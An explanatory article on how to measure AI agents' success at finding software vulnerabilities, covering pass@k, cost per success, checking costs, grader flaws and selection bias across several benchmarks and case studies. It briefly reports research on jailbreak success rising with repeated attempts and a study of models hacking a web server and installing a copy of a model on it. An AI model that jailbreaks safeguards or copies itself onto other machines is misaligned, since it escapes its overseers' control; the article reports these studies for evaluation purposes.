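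Verified best-of-k measures success when the system must pick out its own correct result, using a verifier that would also be available outside the test. The gap between this score and pass@k can widen as the number of attempts grows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama model attempt competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried three ways of choosing a final answer, such as taking the most common one, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

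Security testers often have a better verifier. AddressSanitizer reports a memory error whether or not a test is under way, so pass@k and verified best-of-k should be close when the aim is simply to crash a program through such an error. They can differ in CyberGym's main task, because a researcher outside the test may have no fixed version on which to check the input. Wang and colleagues found 759 cases in which an agent's input crashed the fixed version, so a crash alone would not have shown that the agent had reproduced the right flaw. Some of these inputs were still valuable, because they led the researchers to nine previously unknown flaws. (People may also have to check what the verifier accepts, which adds to the cost.)

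A third measure is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, often written pass^k. Its estimator is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of selections of *k* attempts that contain only successes. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, pass@1 was 34.4%. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, and all five succeeded on 15.5%.

| Measure | Question it answers |
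|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| pass@k | On what share of tasks would *k* attempts include a success? |
| Verified best-of-k | How often would the system deliver a correct result after *k* attempts? |
| All *k* succeed | On what share of tasks can a user count on every one of *k* attempts? |

An attacker who needs one way into a program can ignore failed attempts, so verified best-of-k is the most relevant measure. A company that runs an agent once on each new version of its software needs a high pass@1, and also has reason to care whether the agent would find the same flaw on every run.

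### Sonnet 4.5 with 1, 10 and 30 attempts

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) shows how much repeated attempts can raise a security score. In CyberGym's main task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the known flaws with one attempt each under the public leaderboard's $2 limit. With 30 attempts each and without that limit, it reproduced 66.7%. The 30 attempts cost about $45 per task.

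The two scores differ in both the number of attempts and the spending limit. But $45 for 30 attempts is an average of $1.50 each, so most attempts probably cost less than $2 anyway. The extra attempts therefore probably explain most of the gain, although a few expensive attempts may have succeeded only because the limit was gone.

In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 also discovered previously unknown flaws in 5% of the targets with one attempt and in over 33% with 30. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had scored about 2% on the CyberGym leaderboard. A reader who saw only the single-attempt scores might conclude that both models rarely find new flaws.

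On Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% with ten attempts per task, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released about seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt than the larger Opus 4.1 did with ten. A tester who gave the two models different numbers of attempts could therefore have hidden most of the difference between them. These scores cover 37 of the 40 tasks because Anthropic had technical difficulties with the other three.

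The CyberGym comparison with Opus 4.1 was also unequal. Anthropic exempted Opus 4.1 from the $2 limit in the single-attempt test because its price per token was higher. Sonnet 4.5 still scored higher, so the exemption cannot explain its lead, but the size of the lead does not show how the models would compare with equal budgets.

Later models reached similar scores without repeated attempts. On the benchmark built by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% with a single attempt per task in early 2026, about the same as Sonnet 4.5 with 30. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%. In this case, Sonnet 4.5's score with 30 attempts was an early sign of what a newer model would soon do in one. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may not have solved the same tasks, and their spending limits may have differed.

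Extra attempts add no information once a model solves every task on the first try. Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 100% on the 35 tasks Anthropic used from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, so its pass@10 and pass@30 would also be 100%.

### Why an average cannot be extrapolated

Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5% of targets with one attempt. If every target had a 5% chance of yielding a flaw, 30 attempts would succeed on

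1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79,

or about 79% of targets. Anthropic observed a little over a third. The calculation fails because the targets differ. Some yield a flaw fairly quickly and others hardly ever do, so many of the extra successes fall on targets where the agent has already succeeded.

Suppose each attempt has a 15% chance of success on a third of the targets and no chance on the rest. A single attempt per target would succeed on 5% of all targets. Thirty attempts per target would succeed on nearly all of that third and none of the rest, or 33% of all targets. Both percentages match Anthropic's figures.

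An agent's scores with one attempt and with 30 aren't enough to predict its score with 300. An agent could score 5% with one attempt and 33% with 30 because it has some chance of succeeding on about a third of the targets and no chance on the rest. It would then have found nearly everything it can by the 30th attempt, and its score would stay at 33%. But the chances could also vary smoothly from target to target, with most of them close to zero, and produce the same two scores. In one version of this case (a Beta distribution with parameters of about 0.16 and 3.1), the score rises to just over half with 300 attempts.

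Assuming that every problem is equally hard also overestimates success in the other results. If Sonnet 4.5 had a 28.9% chance of reproducing each known flaw in CyberGym on every attempt, it would reproduce practically all of them within 30 attempts, but it failed on a third. Brown and colleagues report a more extreme case from competitive programming, where a small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%.

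Differences between tasks also raise the share of tasks that an agent solves on every attempt. In the example from Bjarnason and colleagues, if the agent had a 34.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 88% of them and all five times on only 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent was reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others, but an agent that was moderately unreliable on every task could have the same 34.4% average.

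### How the spread of difficulty shapes the curve

Brown and colleagues studied repeated attempts on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks. Scores generally rose smoothly over a very wide range, often by a similar number of points each time the number of attempts was multiplied by ten. On one set of real software-repair tasks, an agent's score rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. For most models and tasks, the researchers could describe the curve approximately by

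log(pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*^*b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data, both negative when the score rises towards 100%. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for a Llama model on formal mathematics proofs. And some models gained nothing. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues thought had seen less code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

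A smooth, slow curve is surprising at first, because the chance that every attempt at a given task fails drops quickly with more attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 21% chance of failing 30 times in a row and less than a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. On each problem or prompt, the chance of repeated failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all of them fell much more slowly, usually as a power law.

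Each further attempt adds less to the score than the one before, because in its first few attempts the agent solves most of the tasks on which it has a good chance. The tasks that remain are increasingly hard.

Schaeffer and colleagues also worked out what spread of difficulty produces a power law. They write the law with the signs reversed, as −log(pass@k) ≈ *ak*^−*b*, with *a* and *b* now positive. Once the agent has solved most tasks, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. Such a curve appears if, and under mild assumptions only if, the number of tasks with a single-attempt chance near *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) when *p* is very small. A smaller *b* means that more tasks have a tiny chance of success, so the score rises more slowly. If *b* were 0.3, a tester would need ten times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share.

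An exception supports this account. Jailbreaks succeeded against one Llama model faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every prompt had succeeded against it within the available number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard prompts to slow the rise in the success rate.

Anthropic's results show the same general pattern as these studies. Scores keep rising with more attempts, but much more slowly than they would if all targets were equally hard. However, these studies did not test vulnerability finding, and Anthropic published too few points to establish whether its curves follow a power law.

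The shape of the curve also depends on how much the attempts differ from one another. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts were more likely to include a success. A tester who tunes a model for single attempts and then repeats them may therefore underestimate what the model could achieve over many attempts.

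Repeated attempts can also use different scaffolds. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four scaffolds with similar individual scores. At least one of the four succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice the success rate of the best single scaffold. The scaffolds may have complementary strengths, as the researchers suggest, but four attempts in the same scaffold would also have raised the total.

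### How uncertain is a pass@k from few attempts?

Even pass@1 is uncertain when it comes from one attempt per task. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, reports tests by Bjarnason and colleagues in which each run covered 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and settings. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. The team's calculations imply that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

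The uncertainty can be much greater for larger values of *k*. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of the standard estimator for one task after *n* attempts. It is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for pass@1, and (1 − *p*)^*n* − (1 − *p*)^(2*n*) when *k* equals *n*.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, a model has a 10% chance of solving each one per attempt, and the tester runs ten attempts per task. The margin of error is about 3 points for pass@1 and 15 points for pass@10. With 30 attempts per task, the margin for pass@10 would fall to about 7 points. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), which tested language models on mathematics and programming, concludes that two to four times *k* attempts per task are enough for a stable estimate of pass@*k*. These margins don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks,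 which matters if the tester wants to generalize to other software.

The standard estimator cannot be used when *k* is larger than *n*. A tester who can make only a few attempts must extrapolate, usually by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the scores and of *k*. Kazdan and colleagues found that this works badly, and some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%. The scores for different values of *k* come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the power law that the line assumes may not hold at small *k* even if it holds at larger *k*.

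They instead estimate how the chance of success varies between tasks and calculate pass@k from that. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and make more attempts on the hardest tasks. On mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data, this predicted the results of up to 1,000 attempts better than the earlier methods. It still depends on the assumed curve and on each attempt being a fresh start, which would not be true of an agent that learned from its earlier attempts.

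Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extended this approach in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* and calculated how uncertain such predictions are. With five attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems, their 95% intervals for results at 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the standard estimator whenever the tester has made at least *k* attempts.

Even if an agent fails in all 30 attempts at a task, its true chance of success per attempt could be as high as about 9.5%. At that rate, another 30 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

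## Which metric matches what attackers and defenders pay?

Pass@k doesn't penalize failed attempts, but their consequences depend on who is using the model. An attacker with a copy of a program's source code can search it offline, fail hundreds of times unnoticed and still profit from finding one real flaw. An intruder on a monitored network may get only one try before the defenders respond. A company searching its own code wants to find most of the flaws without wasting time on false reports. The software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to deal with every report they receive. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts could be valuable to the offline attacker and almost useless to the intruder.

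| Situation | Main cost of failure | Most relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker searching code offline | Computing and checking | Cost per success |
| Intruder on a monitored network | Discovery | Chance of success before discovery |
| Defender searching the company's own code | Missed flaws and false reports | Cost of finding a chosen share of the flaws |
| Maintainer receiving reports | Time spent on each report | Hours of work per genuine flaw |

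### Cost per success

Cost per success is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the cost per success is *c*/*p*. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025) proposes reporting cost per success alongside the success rate.

In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, the model had to move between machines and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved, because many attackers can afford these amounts.

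The $224 is the average cost per success, and an attacker who spends that much on the first challenge still has a 36% chance of failing on every attempt. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 175 attempts, or $670. In general, a 95% chance costs about three times the average cost per success.

The same factor of three helps interpret a test with no successes, where the cost per success is undefined. If many attempts at a task all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. The first result suggests a success costs more than about $3,300, while the second is almost uninformative. Irregular therefore wants testers to state how much they spent before stopping.

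Dollar figures also go out of date. A challenge that costs $500 to solve now might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests repeating the tests or reporting token counts as well. An attacker's costs may differ from the tester's, since a skilled group may have a more efficient scaffold and a novice may be unable to build one as good as the tester's.

### Why the cost falls and then rises with budget

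AISI and Irregular each plotted cost per success against the budget per attempt for a set of difficult tasks. The cost fell and then rose as the budget grew, because almost no attempt succeeds on a very small budget, and much of the extra money in a very large one prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. In Irregular's second challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, less than a fifth of the average for all runs, because failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 turns.

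A made-up example shows the pattern. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts, successful attempts stop early and failed ones use their full allowance.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 | $198 | $49.50 |
| $5 | 20 | $470 | $23.50 |
| $20 | 25 | $1,620 | $64.80 |

Raising the limit from $5 to $20 adds five successes and $1,150 of spending, so each extra success costs an average of $230. The overall cost per success falls when extra successes cost less than the current average and rises when they cost more.

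AISI recommends finding the lowest point on the curve, so that testers don't overestimate the cost of a success. In the example, a tester who reported only the result with a $20 limit would make an attack look almost three times as expensive as it needs to be. But the lowest point doesn't show the most a model can do. The success rate there is 20%, compared with 25% at the higher limit, and a well-funded team might pay for the difference.

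### When a failed attempt ends the attack

Irregular does not recommend cost per success for every situation. A failed attempt on a live system can alert the defenders or permanently close the way in, so an attacker there needs a high chance of success within a few tries.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to discovery with probability *d*, which ends the attack. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

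*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a *p* = 5% chance of success, an attacker who is never discovered eventually succeeds. The chance of eventual success falls to 34% if one failure in ten leads to discovery, and to under 10% if half of them do.

The risk of discovery can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A succeeds in 5% of attempts at $1 each and model B in 50% at $50 each. Model A is cheaper for an offline search, at $20 per success compared with $100. On a network where half of all failures lead to discovery (*d* = 0.5), model B has a 67% chance of succeeding before being discovered and model A less than 10%, however much money the attacker has. A test without active defenders cannot estimate *d*, so its results cannot show how large this effect would be.

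### Adding the cost of checking

Even offline, a finding is useful only if someone can tell that it is true. When people have to check the reports, the cost of a true finding is

(cost per run + reports per run × cost of checking a report) ÷ true findings per run.

A May 2025 experiment by security researcher Sean Heelan provides numbers for this formula. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes the test, which used a flaw Heelan had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code and asked it to look for this type of flaw. The model had no tools or scaffold. The test was easier than an open-ended search because Heelan included just enough levels of code for the model to be able to work out the flaw.

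In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported false flaws 28 times and reported no bug 66 times. (The published counts add up to 102, a discrepancy too small to matter much here.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Assume that a run costs $1. If checking is free, a true finding costs $1 ÷ 0.08 = $12.50. If a person has to check each of the 36 reports at a cost of $100, it costs

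($1 + 0.36 × $100) ÷ 0.08 = $462.50,

or about $460. Checking accounts for 97% of that. Halving the price of a run would save about $6 per true finding, while halving the number of false reports would save $175.

All eight true reports described the same flaw. Someone who checked each report as it arrived and stopped at the first true one would pay about $460 on average. Someone who made all 100 runs and checked every report would pay $3,700 for that one flaw. Cost per success can therefore be far below cost per distinct flaw when an agent keeps finding the same flaw.

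Heelan then gave o3 a larger section of the code, about 12,000 lines, and made another 100 runs, in which the model found the known flaw only once. But while reading the other reports, Heelan found a similar, previously unreported flaw in the code that logs users out. Heelan estimated the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50. At $100 per report, checking alone would cost about $5,100 for each true finding. Heelan also realized from the new report that the fix proposed for the first flaw was inadequate, a benefit that the formula doesn't count.

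### Filtering out false reports

A more expensive run can lower the total cost if it produces fewer false reports. In *slice*, a developer known as noperator combined a conventional code scanner with two language models to look for Heelan's original flaw. The scanner listed 1,722 possible use-after-free flaws. Setting a maximum distance between the two relevant pieces of code cut the list to 217. GPT-5 mini then rejected all but about nine, and GPT-5 examined those more closely.

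This method found the flaw in all 10 runs, at an average of $3.35 per run. One run also produced a second report, which noperator had not reviewed. If checking each report cost $100, each true finding would cost about $113, compared with $460 in Heelan's experiment. But noperator used newer models and developed the search with this flaw in mind, so the comparison probably exaggerates the method's benefit for finding unknown flaws.

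AI agents can do some of the checking cheaply. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), having an agent judge whether an alarm was false cost $0.003 to $0.19 on average, depending on the agent and model. But the agent may also reject true findings. Suppose a filter costing $0.19 per report had removed half of o3's false reports in Heelan's first test, along with two of the eight true ones. The cost of a true finding would have fallen from $460 to about $350. That would suit an attacker who needs only one flaw, but a defender might not want to lose a quarter of the true reports.

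### Crash detectors and logic errors

A crash detector makes checking cost almost nothing, so large numbers of attempts become worthwhile. If o3's reports in the larger test had come with inputs that a computer could check, then at $1 per run and a 1% success rate, finding the known flaw would have cost about $100. Heelan wrote in reply to a reader that with a way to verify results, it doesn't matter if a model produces 99% nonsense.

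Without such a check, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the number of false reports. Further attempts also find new flaws less often, so each new flaw costs more to find.

Crash detectors can be very reliable, as Anthropic found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 112 bug reports Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for the Firefox browser proved to be real. However, a crash detector needs an input that triggers the flaw. In Heelan's experiment, o3 only read the code, so someone would first have had to build that input.

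Logic errors usually have no equivalent check. If a login function lets someone in without a password, the program doesn't crash or do anything else a general-purpose detector would flag. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several complete login bypasses, but acknowledge they could not confirm logic errors as reliably as memory errors. To confirm a logic error, someone has to work out what the program should allow and compare that with what it does. The $460 estimate is therefore a better guide for logic errors than the $12.50 one.

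### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source software for flaws the organizers had planted, and tried to repair them, without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, or 25 by the later count in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

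DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for reported flaws. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney defined a successful task as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report, or a bundle linking these. One flaw could therefore count as several successes, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw.

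The figure of $152 per success is also hard to reconcile with the teams' total spending of $359,000, which included $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. The tables published by Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 correct submissions after excluding duplicates, or over $800 each. Duplicates may explain the gap, since one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

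Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per distinct flaw, or about $5,000 if the 18 real ones are included. These figures overstate what a single buyer would pay, because seven teams paid to find many of the same flaws and the money also covered patching.

The best team depends on the measure, as the results of four of the seven show:

| Team | Final score | Total spending | Points per $1,000 | Correct submissions |
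|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 3.80 | 91% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 5.54 | 89% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 6.63 | 44% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 2.35 | 95% |

Theori scored the most points per dollar, and it would have finished second without the 16.3 points it lost for incorrect submissions. The penalty was fairly mild, since a team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost only 6% of its score there. An overworked maintainer would probably choose a larger penalty. The scores reflect reliability as well as skill, because several systems broke down during the final.

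A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that checking a model's work can cost more than running the model. Claude Code wrote patches for the planted flaws at a cost of $119.53. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic test, and the review took one person-week. If that week cost $4,000, each of the 33 correct patches cost about $125, of which less than $4 was for the model. The experiment was about repairing flaws rather than finding them, but a false report of a logic error would need the same kind of human review.

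### Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found it cost less than $50, but they caution that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000.

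The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, for example, the average cost would be about $500 per finding. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who wanted only a flaw as serious as this one would need to budget about $20,000, while a defender who valued every finding could use the $500 average. The $50 figure leaves out the failures, so it doesn't estimate what either would pay.

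Anthropic had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws and assigned each agent a different file. This reduced duplicates and meant that the 1,000 runs were not repeated attempts at the same task. The same method found several flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in several hundred runs costing about $10,000.

The totals exclude human checking. Anthropic hired security contractors to validate reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. But human review had not kept pace with Anthropic's thousands of other findings, as the headline of Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* indicates.

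### Finding most of the flaws

A defender cares about the flaws that remain after the search, and cost per success doesn't count them. An agent that repeatedly finds the easiest flaw can have a low cost per success while missing everything else. METR (2026) describes a measure that suits a defender better. The tester chooses a target score and reports the lowest spending at which the model reaches it. If the model never reaches the target, the measure has no finite value. Testers also need to know how many flaws there are, so they can calculate the measure for planted or previously known flaws but not for a search of new software.

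The last few vulnerabilities can cost much more to find than the average one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) measures how many findings a person must read for each vulnerability discovered. With one of the methods tested, reading only the first finding for each function uncovered 54% of the vulnerabilities, at 1.9 findings per vulnerability. Reading further down the lists raised the share to 60% and the average to 5.0. For every 100 vulnerabilities in the code, a person would read about 200 more findings to discover six more vulnerabilities, or roughly 33 findings each. If reading each finding cost $100, each of those six would cost about $3,300.

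Other defensive work may benefit less from a larger computing budget. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success in investigating security alerts depended more on disciplined use of tools and data than on how much reasoning the model's budget allowed.

### What maintainers pay

The person who runs the model often leaves others to check its reports. Someone who sent all 36 of o3's reports to the ksmbd developers would have paid $12.50 per true finding, and the developers would have had to work out which reports were true.

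In July 2025, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each security report to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Only about 5% of that year's reports had described genuine vulnerabilities, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours for each genuine one. In comparison, curl's bug bounty had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019, or about $1,100 each.

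The reports later became more accurate. Curl ended its bounty in February 2026, and in April Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that 15–16% of reports identified genuine vulnerabilities, even though almost all reporters now used AI. If each report took as long to check as before, the work per genuine vulnerability had fallen to between 10 and 80 hours. Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs, so they still had some value. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* recorded seven reports in one week that month, one of which the team confirmed.

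The total workload still rose, because the growth in reports added more work than their accuracy saved. Curl received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025 and more than one a day by May 2026, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Under the same assumption about checking time, the weekly total rose from 3–24 hours to at least 10–84 hours. Stenberg had noted that some of the seven people on the security team might have only three hours a week for curl.

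Maintainers also have to fix the real flaws. The curl release planned for 14 October 2026 contained fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, and the team brought it forward by a few weeks because one was serious (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

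## When do many attempts overstate skill?

Allowing more attempts, more money and better prompts usually reveals ability that a stricter test would miss, but it can also give a high score to an agent with very little skill. An agent that guesses often enough will sometimes be right, and a tester who tries enough models, prompts and targets will find a combination that does well by chance. If neither effect had a limit, a large enough budget could produce almost any score, and gains from repeated attempts would not be evidence of the model's skill.

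### Weak graders and answer keys

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of worthless answers. An agent with no skill would pass 2% of the tasks with one attempt each, 45% with 30 attempts and 87% with 100. An error rate that hardly matters for pass@1 can therefore make pass@100 meaningless. Project Naptime's memory corruption tests had a weakness of this kind, in the form of an unintended solution.

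Guessing works best when there are few possible answers. If the question is whether a piece of code is vulnerable, an agent that picks yes or no at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. It would almost never guess the secret string in a CTF task.

CyberGym scores depend on which crashes the grader accepts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a compilation of public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that leading models would score at least 95% if any crash of the program counted. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% under the benchmark's actual rule, which rejects inputs that also crash the fixed version.

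Testers can also use the answer key to choose which attempts to count. In its CTF tests, OpenAI makes 16 attempts per task and records pass@12 over "the best set" of them, according to a company description quoted by Epoch AI. If that means the 12 attempts with the most successes, the score equals pass@16. For a task that a model solves in 5% of attempts, this would raise the result from 46% to 56%.

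Epoch AI made a similar choice in its analysis of ExploitBench. For each bug, it took the better of a model's results with and without the messages prompting the model to continue. Someone with a new target could not know which set-up would do better, so they would have to pay to run both.

Memorized benchmark answers are a further source of inflation, and they can raise a score even on the first attempt.

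### How much does selection add?

A score can be too high even with a perfect grader if the tester reports only the best of several results. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and the tester tries ten equally good configurations, such as ten different prompts. Each would solve 30% of the tasks in the long run. The standard deviation of a single score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed score averages

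30% + 1.54 × 7.2% ≈ 41%.

With 100 configurations, it would average about 48%. A larger benchmark reduces the excess. With ten configurations, the excess falls from 11 points to about 3.5 if the benchmark has 400 tasks.

The calculation assumes that every attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. But all the configurations face the same tasks, some of which may be easy or impossible for all of them. If half the tasks were impossible and each configuration had a 60% chance on the others, the best of ten would average about 38%. If every configuration always solved the same 12 tasks and no others, all ten would score 30%. Repeating the test with the winning configuration would reveal any inflation, because its score on fresh attempts would average 30%.

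Picking the best configuration overstates skill most when each configuration has only a few runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a simple web server and install a copy of a model on it. The study used 22 versions of the prompt and pooled the results. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse. If those 47 runs were spread evenly, each prompt had about two. Even if all the prompts were equally good, there would then be a better than even chance that at least one succeeded in every run.

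Nine successes in 47 runs is 19%, but the rate falls to 7% if the 77 additional runs that were refused count as failures. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored 33% when refused runs are excluded. When refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B scored 27% and GPT-5.4 scored 15%. Air and colleagues published both sets of counts, so readers can calculate either rate.

A tester can also choose the target. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tried a simple scanner on 15 flaws it had previously found in the encryption library OpenSSL. The scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort explains in *System Over Model* that the results table includes the flaw the scanner detected most reliably. A reader who saw only the table would overestimate the scanner.

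Some reports omit the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Without the number of runs and the spending for each model, the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the model.

### Baselines that expose brute force

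Testers can measure how much a model contributes by comparing it with a baseline that has no skill. The simplest baseline is random inputs, with the same verifier and the same number of tries. In Meta's original format, GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly matched GPT-4 Turbo across 20 answers. Testing random inputs of different lengths would have shown how much of both scores came from guessing.

A conventional fuzzer is a more demanding baseline. It can try millions of inputs for the price of one agent attempt, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget rather than the same number of attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts at $1 each, for an average of $100 per success. A fuzzer that costs $0.00001 per input and succeeds once in ten million inputs also costs $100 per success, so the agent would have no cost advantage on that program.

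Heavily fuzzed software already provides part of this baseline. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which people have fuzzed for years. The flaw appears only when a video frame contains tens of thousands of slices, and ordinary videos use a handful. Random changes to a video file would hardly ever produce such a frame, but a model that reads the code can notice that a counter has no upper limit. The finding is good evidence of something other than brute force, but it doesn't show what a fuzzer aimed at that part of FFmpeg would have found for the roughly $10,000 that Anthropic's search cost.

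The third baseline is code known to be sound, usually the same code after the developers fixed it. An agent that reports a flaw in both versions hasn't shown that it can recognize the flaw. This check matters most when the agent only reads code, because there is no crash detector to separate true reports from false ones.

### Is pass@k merely luck?

A flaw that an agent finds by luck in one of 100 attempts is still a real flaw, so pass@100 is right to count it. The lucky score of a configuration selected for that score, however, disappears on the next test. In the example with 40 tasks, the ten configurations together make ten attempts at each task. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success and a crash detector identifies the successes, the ten together solve 97% of the tasks, so the reported 41% is far too low for the whole system, even though it is too high for any one configuration.

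When a verifier can easily pick out lucky successes, the model, scaffold, verifier and budget together therefore have a real ability to find flaws. Any single answer can still be unreliable, as with the one-in-100 agent, whose answers are wrong 99% of the time. And if random inputs or a fuzzer would have found the same flaw on the same budget, the success is due to the verifier and the budget.

### What did Anthropic claim about Mythos Preview?

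In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and gave selected organizations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few of the flaws in detail because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. For some of the others, they published hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let readers check that Anthropic had not changed its reports.

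At first, outsiders could verify very little. The security company VulnCheck searched a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found 40 entries, called CVEs, that credited Anthropic's researchers. Only one of them explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

Epoch AI's compilation, published in June, treated finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI attributes their view partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

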